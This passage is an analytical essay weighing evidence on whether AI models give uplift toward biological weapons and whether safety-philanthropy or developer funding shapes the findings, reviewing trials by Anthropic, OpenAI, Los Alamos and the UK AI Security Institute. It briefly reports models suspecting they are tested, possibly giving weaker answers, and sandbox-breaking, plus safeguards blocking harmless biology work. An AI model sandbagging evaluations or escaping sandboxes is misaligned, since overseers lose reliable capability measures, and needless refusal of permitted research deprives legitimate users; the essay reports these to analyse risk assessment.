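Anthropic later replaced the planning task with a virology task. It recruited biologists with PhDs but no experience with biological weapons and gave them 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult, previously published laboratory procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

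The Opus 4.5 trial compared 10 people who had the model with 11 who did not. The group with the model reportedly scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and released the model under the same ASL-3 precautions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a model that the company initially withheld from general release, describes the next trial. Twelve people used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group of six had only the internet. Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, though it gave no p-value. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 out of 1 for the Mythos Preview group and 0.37 for the control group. These averages compare 12 people with six. The trial's total sample of 33 also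 includes the Opus 4.6 users and five runs in which Mythos Preview worked without a person.

Even those scores are somewhat uncertain, because they come from a chart, not from Anthropic's text. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives 0.27 for a control group. This may be the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, which Anthropic included in the chart for comparison.

| Model | People with AI | Control group | Result |
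|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PhDs | 25 | 25 | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| GPT-4, students | 25 | 25 | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, planning | 8–10 | 8–10 | 42% against 25% |
| Claude Opus 4, planning | 8–10 | 8–10 | 63% against 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology | 10 | 11 | 1.97 times the control score |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology | 12 | 6 | 0.64 against 0.37 |

These results do not show a steady rise in uplift. On the planning task, uplift rose from 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 times with Opus 4. The virology trials used a different task and participants who knew far more biology, so their results can't be added to that trend. Within those trials, uplift appears to have fallen from 1.97 times with Opus 4.5 to about 1.73 times with Mythos Preview, if the reported scores are right.

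The results differed when measured by critical failures, which averaged 5.6 per protocol with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, the newest model, had the fewest, but Opus 4.6 had more than the older Opus 4.5. Some of this variation could be due to the small groups or the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days and the others over three. No participant produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

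Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the PhD biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar result with novices. If people with PhDs don't improve on the model's written work either, further such trials may mostly measure the model. They would still leave out the laboratory work, which Anthropic acknowledged would be difficult even with a perfect protocol.

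### One threshold reached, the next one not

Since February 2026, Anthropic has judged biological risk against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to produce new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

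Anthropic said it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. More than a dozen experts had rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic had treated a median of 2 as a sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three, but no expert gave a 4. Experts praised the model's ability to summarise research across fields, but found it overconfident and inclined to suggest needlessly complicated methods.

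Ten other PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic reported no control group, so the exercise is better evidence of the quality of the plans than of how much the model helped.

Anthropic also admitted that, on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave CB-2 actors "significant help", because they made people more productive in general. It said it meant the threshold to cover a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably rewrite the policy to say so. The clarification is sensible, since a threshold that any useful research tool meets would serve no purpose. But Anthropic offered it while assessing a model that might otherwise have met the threshold, which is when a company has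 the strongest reason to prefer a narrower definition.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, but much less clearly than before. Fable and Mythos are versions of one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the definition of CB-2, and the difference is whether the help extends to new and far more destructive weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that the model behind the 5.1 versions had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said it was somewhat uncertain about CB-2.

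Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the newest pair of models. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Graders estimated that people who wrote reports with Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce them without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

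In one exercise, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another, about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. These are opinions that a control group could have tested. They call for caution because the control group in the Active Site trial also grew more confident that AI would have helped, despite the trial's null result.

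Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". That is too harsh for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published specific benchmarks for the expert ratings. It more fairly describes how Anthropic combined ratings, trials and automated scores into a single verdict.

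### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI issued its best-known warning about biology in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI uses that level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The warning did not come from a trial with people. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice in this way, and that it was applying the associated safeguards as a precaution.

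OpenAI had signalled the decision a month earlier. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors to the o3 model to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company explained that it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. This is a coherent argument for acting early, but the High label reflects how OpenAI chose to treat the model, so it isn't evidence of a measured effect on what novices can do.

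OpenAI does not appear to have published another controlled trial like the one in 2024. In December 2025 it reported laboratory work in which AI improved an existing procedure, but this showed what the AI could do, not how much it helps people. Not all of OpenAI's published scores are alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the experts' 54%.

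An earlier omission made a model look safer. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it reported that the model scored 81% on a biology benchmark but did not mention that human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. Readers who saw only the model's score would not have known that it had matched the experts, which mattered for deciding whether the model could help a novice. OpenAI may not have intended to mislead anyone, since the experts' score was already public.

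### What Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek disclose

Other developers have published much less about how their models affect people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, with none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. The OpenAI entry evidently leaves out the GPT-4 study, so the comparison is a better guide to recent models than to the full history of such trials. Readers can easily check the gap it found against the companies' own documents.

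Google DeepMind relies mainly on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that fixed sets of questions that a computer could grade made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's published biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. In its 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared the model's scores with those of experts. Like the Virology Capabilities Test, such comparisons do not measure uplift.

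Meta has said that it ran an uplift trial with novices for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. It gave no figures, so the trial can't count as a null result or as evidence of uplift. The missing figures matter more for Meta than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because anyone could download Llama 4, and Meta can't withdraw it if the trial turns out to have been flawed. People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the hackathon that Gopal and colleagues ran in 2023 had used an earlier Llama model altered in this way.

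DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are also free to download, appears to have disclosed no biological testing. Outsiders can't tell whether it tested and found nothing, tested and found something, or never tested. Critics who suspect that companies hide awkward results can point to Meta and DeepSeek, but a lack of interest in the subject would also explain the silence.

### Exaggeration, reassurance or better models?

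Companies have incentives both to report that their models are highly capable in biology and to play this down. On its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic promotes Mythos as its most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology research, and offers it to organisations that pass a vetting process. A finding of high capability therefore helps to sell the model to biologists. On the same page, Anthropic warns that these abilities could also help someone make dangerous weapons.

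Fable's safeguards also make the model harder to sell, because they block most biology research tasks, including harmless ones, and hand them to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The changes suggest that the original safeguards hindered customers, and a company that only wanted publicity could have warned of the risk without adding them.

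Neither a wish to exaggerate the danger nor a wish to reassure people can alone explain Anthropic's decisions. The company reported that every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained a critical failure, and it kept placing its strongest models below CB-2, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to exaggerate. It also took on the expense of ASL-3 for Opus 4, when it could have reassured people by pointing out that the model was under the company's own limit of 2.8 times.

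A more sophisticated critic could argue that Anthropic wants its models to seem dangerous enough to impress customers and legislators, but safe enough to sell. That would explain why it places them above the lower threshold and below the higher one. This objection is serious, but an honest company with a moderately dangerous model would publish the same thing. Anthropic could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by committing in advance of each round of tests to which combination of results would put a model over CB-2.

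A simpler explanation for the figures is that the models improved. On the planning task, uplift was larger with Opus 4 than with the two weaker models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where graders have no discretion, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. Zhang and colleagues also found a large uplift with models from several developers. But the human trials are too small and too different from one another to show how fast uplift is rising, or even that it rose between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

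Anthropic's choice of comparison also makes measured uplift likely to grow as AI improves, even if each new release adds little to what is already available. It judges uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. This is a fair way to measure how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, but it does not show how much one new model adds for someone who can already use last year's models or a rival's.

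OpenAI released the data behind its 2024 calculations, so outsiders can check them, but it withheld the tasks and scoring guide to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders can check less of Anthropic's work, because the company keeps some biological thresholds and results secret, though it says it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. It has not published individual scores from the Opus 4 or Mythos Preview trials. An unconnected team can't easily repeat those trials either, because the participants used versions of the models without safeguards, which the public can't get. The Mythos Preview trial used an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic finally assessed, and readers have to accept the company's judgement that the two were equally capable.

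Some outsiders get access to models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security. Both versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model gives weaker answers when it suspects a test, a low score in biology could understate what it would do for an attacker, regardless of who paid for the test.

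## What do governments and unaffiliated experts conclude?

If funders shape findings about AI and biological weapons, researchers with other sources of money should reach different conclusions. However, few government and university researchers are fully separate from safety philanthropy or AI developers, because the subject has few specialists and testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission. Most official bodies also rely on other people's experiments. Only two of the sources below, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US and the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own comparisons of people with and without AI.

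### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, began testing AI in biology with OpenAI in July 2024. Pannu and colleagues described the early tests, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory techniques. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) later reported a randomised pilot trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had never done wet-lab work.

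The laboratory paid for the trial from its own research budget, and one of its fellowships supported the lead author. OpenAI provided access to its models, and two of its employees gave technical help. Under the rules above, in-kind help counts as funding, so the trial's funding is mixed. It is unknown whether OpenAI had any say in the design or the text. No safety philanthropy appears among the funders.

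The researchers randomly assigned five participants to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Each person worked alone for about three days on a harmless but fiddly task: putting a supplied gene into a common laboratory bacterium and getting it to make a protein. An expert helped anyone who was stuck, and people who failed could try once more.

| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
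|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group was ahead on every measure, but luck could easily explain its lead. If ChatGPT made no difference, the group would still have led by at least this much on the first attempt about 26% of the time. Counting success within two attempts, it would have led by at least one person half the time. The trial was also so small that, once three of the five people without AI had finished the task, even a perfect score in the ChatGPT group would not have been statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was underpowered and the task too easy to separate the groups well.

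After a second attempt, the number of people who had finished without AI rose from one to three. But before that attempt they had practised, and an expert had given them brief guidance, which an attacker working alone would not have. This guidance probably raised both groups' scores and may have hidden some of what ChatGPT contributed.

The researchers' laboratory observations are more informative than the scores. In preparatory work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk to them. Many found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version in the main trial, which gave written answers, seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed their work.

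Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the results were "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are just as consistent with no uplift. They also argued that statistical significance tests make little sense for such trials because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and that it is better to record in detail where people go wrong. Detailed records would help, but differences between people are the reason to use statistical tests. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether a lead of one person is due to the AI or to that person's aptitude or motivation.

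More usefully, they proposed setting the size of a trial's AI group by dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability were 1%, about 100 people should have the AI, so that the researchers could see a success that happens only once in 100 attempts. The Active Site trial came fairly close, with 77 people in its AI group.

Active Site's trial, which Sentinel Bio helped to fund, also had a null result with signs of a modest benefit on some tasks. If safety philanthropy had pushed that trial towards alarm, a laboratory without such funding might have found less benefit, but Los Alamos didn't. The Los Alamos study had only ten participants, so this is slight evidence against the capture hypothesis. Los Alamos also has its own interests, since its researchers called for large laboratory trials, possibly run by a consortium, and a national laboratory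 would be a natural place to hold them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 and funds it, but some of its staff have ties to the safety community. Contributors to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) include Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and later worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy has funded the centre, which produced the policy paper that 1a3orn audited. Another contributor, Jonas Sandbrink, had written about the misuse of AI in biology while he was a researcher at Oxford. The institute also commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants. These links make the institute a weaker comparison group, though they don't show that safety philanthropy influenced its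 work on biology.

The institute's most important biological result came from asking people without a scientific background to write plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Advanced AI clearly helped with this written task. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with advanced AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made people almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan. But the institute's figure was an odds ratio of 4.7, so that would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without AI. If 20% had succeeded without it, about 54% would have succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many. If half had succeeded without it, about 82% would have succeeded with it, or 1.6 times as many. The institute did not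 publish the success rates, so readers can't tell how much more likely AI made success.

It did not publish the number of participants either. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a confidence interval this narrow would require at least 130 plans in each group. If each person wrote one plan, the study was larger than any of the other trials discussed so far. But some people may have written several, so the number of participants could be much smaller.

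The UK AI Security Institute reported that beginners in its own studies could complete difficult laboratory tasks with help from a language model, but it gave no figures for a control group. At Los Alamos, three of the five beginners without AI also finished their task, so success with AI does not by itself show that the AI was responsible. The institute's claim is weak evidence of uplift until it publishes a comparison. It said it hoped to release more of these results, but it does not appear to have published a full study of beginners in the laboratory since.

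The institute also reported that novices who used AI more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The AI may have helped them, or the most motivated people may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Active Site found no significant link between heavier AI use and success in growing cells.

The institute's tests of the models alone match SecureBio's results. It wrote its own questions on laboratory troubleshooting and gave them to people with PhDs, who scored 44% on the biology questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, which implies a score of about 83%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every leading model the institute tested could do so. Models also did much better than experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio co-produced.

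A government body with different questions and different experts found the same thing, which counts against the idea that SecureBio designed its test to produce an alarming score. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could inspect the institute's questions, which it keeps private to prevent misuse. Another weakness is that language models graded the answers, and the institute acknowledged that checking such graders is still a problem.

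Not all of the institute's results were alarming. Models could find the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the whole design. The institute warned that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, but also that its methods could underestimate what models can do.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) described the report as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. The report would do this better if it included the missing success rates and sample sizes. Anthropic's system cards have similar omissions, so incomplete reporting is not limited to companies with something to sell.

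### Two US administrations

Official views in Washington changed between 2024 and 2025, though none of the documents below contained a new experiment. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because they provided no information beyond what was already on the internet.

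Several of 1a3orn's readers had pointed out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that public information can still be hard to use. The commission also had little experimental evidence, because it reached its view in the same month that RAND and OpenAI published their controlled experiments. But it is an example of an official body siding with the sceptics while Open Philanthropy was funding fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices.

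The Department of Homeland Security was more worried. In a 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It pointed to existing gaps in the regulation of biological and chemical research, which AI could make more dangerous. The department was warning about what might happen as the technology advanced, and it did not measure what the models of 2024 could do.

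President Biden's 2023 order on AI required that report, and RAND reportedly helped write the order. Critics could therefore argue that a group with safety funding helped choose the question. But the order also required the department to consult the Department of Energy, AI developers, academics and outside testers, so many others besides RAND had a chance to influence the answer.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration was openly hostile to much of the AI safety movement. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, promised to remove regulations that slowed AI down. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, accused Anthropic a few months later of using fear to obtain regulation.

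Even so, the plan included a biosecurity section, which accepted that AI could open new routes for malicious people to make dangerous pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and that suppliers should share information about suspicious customers. It also assigned a government centre to test advanced AI models for national security risks. Safety philanthropies had long supported DNA screening, and Esvelt had recommended it too.

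The plan makes it harder to argue that only people with safety funding take the risk seriously, because the administration had little reason to please Open Philanthropy and a political reason to dismiss the danger. The plan does not show that the risk is large, since it contains no data. The administration also had its own reasons to worry about biology. Many of its members believed that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and in May 2025 Trump had signed an order restricting research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

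### What the National Academies said AI could not design

Biden's order also led to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies, which are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science. The Department of Defense sponsored the study, with support from the National Academy of Sciences itself. The department also gave guidance on the study's scope, but the committee had final responsibility for the conclusions.

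The committee's 12 members came mostly from universities, government research and biotechnology companies. One worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and another at Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms for customers. Committee member Gigi Kwik Gronvall works at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, which received the grant that an outside donor made on Sentinel Bio's advice. The committee's invited speakers included Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded. One of the reviewers was McKelvey of RAND, who later co-wrote the paper arguing that current models increase the risk. The National Academies did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

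People with safety funding or strong worries about AI thus had several chances to make their case, but the committee still reached a measured conclusion. It focused on AI tools built for biology, which predict or design molecules, and gave chatbots less attention. It divided the danger into three cases.

| Task | What the committee concluded in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing simple molecules such as toxins | Existing tools can do it, but the harm would probably be local |
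| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | Tools may predict some relevant features, but the data and models are inadequate |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No available tool can do it, and no suitable training data are known to exist |

The National Academies also stressed that a biological agent designed on a computer cannot cause harm until someone makes it. AI does not necessarily make that step easier, although better automated laboratories might. One committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian". The committee recommended that the government watch for developments such as large datasets linking viruses' genes to the severity of disease, and reassess the risk when they appear.

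The committee's findings don't conflict with the uplift studies, because it asked a different question. A chatbot can help a beginner follow known methods without being able to invent a virus. The findings are better evidence against fears of entirely new pathogens, but even on that question they are becoming outdated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers later used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes worked when tested.

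Those viruses can't infect people, and the researchers based them on a small, well-studied natural virus. Other work suggests that the method works only for sequences close to known ones. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has published a demonstration of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The committee's statement about designing viruses from scratch therefore still holds for human pathogens, but it may no longer hold for viruses in general.

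Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, who helped to create Evo, wrote the background paper on AI models that the committee commissioned. His expertise was valuable, but people who build such tools also have an interest in keeping research on them free of restrictions. That conflict of interest could lead them to understate the risks rather than exaggerate them.

### The argument from hands-on skill

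The most developed sceptical argument is older than chatbots. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University study how people have made, or failed to make, biological weapons. Vogel published *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* in 2013 and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley published *Barriers to Bioweapons* in 2014. Funders of AI safety had barely begun to support work on the subject then, so neither could have been writing for or against them. It is unknown who paid for all of the research behind the books.

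Both authors argue that biological work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Written instructions leave much of it out, sometimes because the experts don't realise they are doing anything special. An attacker may have all the published information and still fail. If so, making information easier to get will help attackers less than people expect.

Vogel examined the American team that built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that the team relied on craft skills that its scientific paper did not fully convey. Many commentators had taken the team's work as proof that anyone could make a virus from information on the internet.

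Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasised the role of organisations. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received detailed instructions but still needed experienced people from older plants and several years of adjustment. Secrecy also makes it harder for groups to learn from mistakes, because it discourages open discussion. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths.

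These cases are good evidence that documents alone are often not enough. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer a follow-up question, explain an unfamiliar term or suggest why an experiment failed. The main question is whether such help can replace an experienced colleague. Brent and McKelvey think it largely can.

The laboratory trials give the sceptics some support. In the Active Site trial, chatbots gave beginners wrong DNA sequences and did not give them a significant advantage overall. In the preparatory work at Los Alamos, ChatGPT could not give reliable instructions for the equipment in front of people, which requires local knowledge that a colleague would have. But neither trial was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit, and the red-button error seemed to disappear with a different version of ChatGPT, so the remaining errors may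 not persist either.

The historical record also has a selection problem. Scholars can study states and cults that failed and large programmes that eventually succeeded, but a small group that quietly acquired the skill and never used it would leave little trace. Brent and McKelvey's example of Breivik has the opposite weakness, since they chose him because he succeeded. Neither kind of case study can show how often a determined amateur would fail.

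This argument may be a reason to worry about skilled people using AI, though some have interpreted it as a reason not to worry about AI. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, AI should be most dangerous when used by people who already have it. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, notice a wrong answer and carry out a good suggestion.

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help specialists work faster and troubleshoot, and to help scientists from neighbouring fields do unfamiliar work. States might gain little beyond what they can already do, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal when combined with their staff and equipment. An insider at a laboratory could also get past the checks that stop outsiders. These predictions are reasonable, but Chan and colleagues offer few direct measurements of them. Their best example is CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that junior researchers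 used to carry out successful gene-editing experiments, though those researchers had some training and the task was ordinary science.

Jens Kuhn, a virologist at a US government research facility, co-wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that documented how hard even well-resourced specialists found the work. He also sat on the National Academies committee. He and Vogel served on the advisory board of the Active Site trial, so its designers had access to informed sceptics as well as to their funders' representatives.

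### A sceptical review with authors from AI companies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which critics of safety philanthropy often cite as an independent assessment, appears to be independent of that philanthropy but not of AI developers. Its lead author, Aidan Peppin, and its last author, Sara Hooker, worked at the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models. A third author, Nick Frosst, co-founded Cohere, and a fourth, Marie Pellat, worked at the French developer Mistral AI. The other nine came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Because developers' employees were among the authors, the review counts as developer-funded under the rules above.

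The authors found only four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. The others were the RAND exercise, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Anthropic said its test showed "minor uplift" but didn't report whether the difference was statistically significant.

The authors noticed that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in all three of the studies with a comparison, so the reassuring evidence, like the alarming evidence from SecureBio, depended on a few people. Nothing in the review shows that Gryphon's tasks or scoring tended to hide the benefits of AI, but if they did, all three studies could have been wrong for the same reason.

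The review's wording sometimes goes further than its evidence. It says the three comparisons found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's teams did slightly better than the control teams with one model and worse with the other, and the significance of Anthropic's result was unclear. It also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that uplift does not exist, though none of the studies was large enough to support that conclusion. The spin towards reassurance is mild, because the authors also wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk.

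One of their recommendations was that policymakers concentrate on AI models made or adapted for biology, and not on all general-purpose models. This advice would benefit their employers if regulators followed it, because Cohere and Mistral mainly sell general-purpose models. There is also a good scientific case for it, because specialised tools can do things that chatbots can't, and the National Academies paid most attention to those tools too. But the recommendation rests partly on the belief that chatbots add little, and the later studies by Zhang and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute found large uplift on written tasks.

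The authors made a stronger argument when they asked researchers to study the whole route to an attack. Planning is an early step, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to spread the agent. To show how rare those skills are, they cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary training and materials. One of their two sources was testimony by Kevin Esvelt, who used such figures to argue that the danger was already serious. The estimate can support either side because 30,000 is a small part of humanity but a very large number of potential attackers.

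### The international report and other reviews

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has the broadest authorship of any assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations supported it, and the British government published it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, chaired it. His nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The UK AI Security Institute provided the report's secretariat. A critic could therefore reasonably object to calling the report independent.

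The writers and advisers are a more balanced group than the choice of chair might suggest. They include Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the policy paper that 1a3orn audited; Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI.

They agreed that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. They reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. They also wrote that it was still difficult to judge how much practical obstacles would hinder attackers.

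The statement about safeguards is accurate, but it is not separate evidence of danger, because it repeats the precautionary decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made about their own models. If the companies had misjudged their tests, the international report would have repeated the mistake. It is more revealing that people from both sides of the argument accepted the same description of what was known and unknown.

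University researchers also disagree. Chan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin concluded that uplift exists but mainly affects work on a computer, while practical skill remains a substantial barrier in the laboratory. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a more alarming assessment. It says that physical obstacles still matter but are weakening, and that an attack by someone with minimal training is closer than policymakers assume. It also argues that the US must keep its lead in AI and that excessive regulation could harm that lead, so it is hardly a case for a halt. Who funded the two reviews is unknown.

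Neither review tested anyone, and secondhand evidence can be overstated as one paper cites another. Chan and colleagues write that Brent and McKelvey had shown that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, but no user had followed the models' guidance. Chan and colleagues also describe their paper as a later response to the kind of evidence in the Active Site trial, although its first version appeared before that trial began. Chan and colleagues had no evident reason to favour either side, and 1a3orn found similar overstatements in papers with safety funding, so careless citation is not good evidence of a funder's influence.

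### How independent the comparison group is

The table applies the earlier rules to the main sources. The conclusion column refers to the models or tools available at the time.

| Source | Payer | Funder's role | Measured result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Mixed | Unknown for OpenAI | Null | Open |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Had a say | Uplift in writing plans; no comparison published for laboratory work | Mixed |
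| National Academies | Government and the academy itself | Had a say in the scope | No comparison | Mixed |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | AI developer | Had a say | No comparison | Low risk |
| International AI Safety Report | Government | Unknown | No comparison | Open |
| Chan and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | Mixed |
| Belfer Center | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | High risk |

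Among the sources outside safety philanthropy, only the review with authors from AI companies plainly concluded that the risk was low, and it appeared in 2024, before most of the evidence of uplift. The two bodies that ran their own comparisons found much the same as the safety-funded and developer-run studies had, with a large benefit on written tasks and no proven benefit in the laboratory.

The critic could reply that the comparison group isn't independent, because the UK AI Security Institute employs people from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, and OpenAI helped Los Alamos. This gives some reason to doubt the institute's general warnings, which depend on its staff's judgement. It gives less reason to doubt the 4.7-fold difference in odds, unless the staff also distorted the scoring or the choice of task. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the institute has not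 published the details.

People on each side of the debate also contribute to the other side's work. McKelvey reviewed the National Academies' cautious assessment, and sceptics advised the Active Site trial. Three people who wrote the sceptical review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked on a report chaired by Bengio. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also thanks Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI for his comments. In such a small field, a critic who disqualified everyone with a link to safety philanthropy would also have to discard some of the best-known sceptics.

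## Does study design explain the results better than funding does?

The uplift studies differ in their tasks, participants and AI models, as well as their funders. If funding shapes the results, studies with similar designs and different funders should have different results. If design matters more, results should change with the task or the model even when the funder stays the same.

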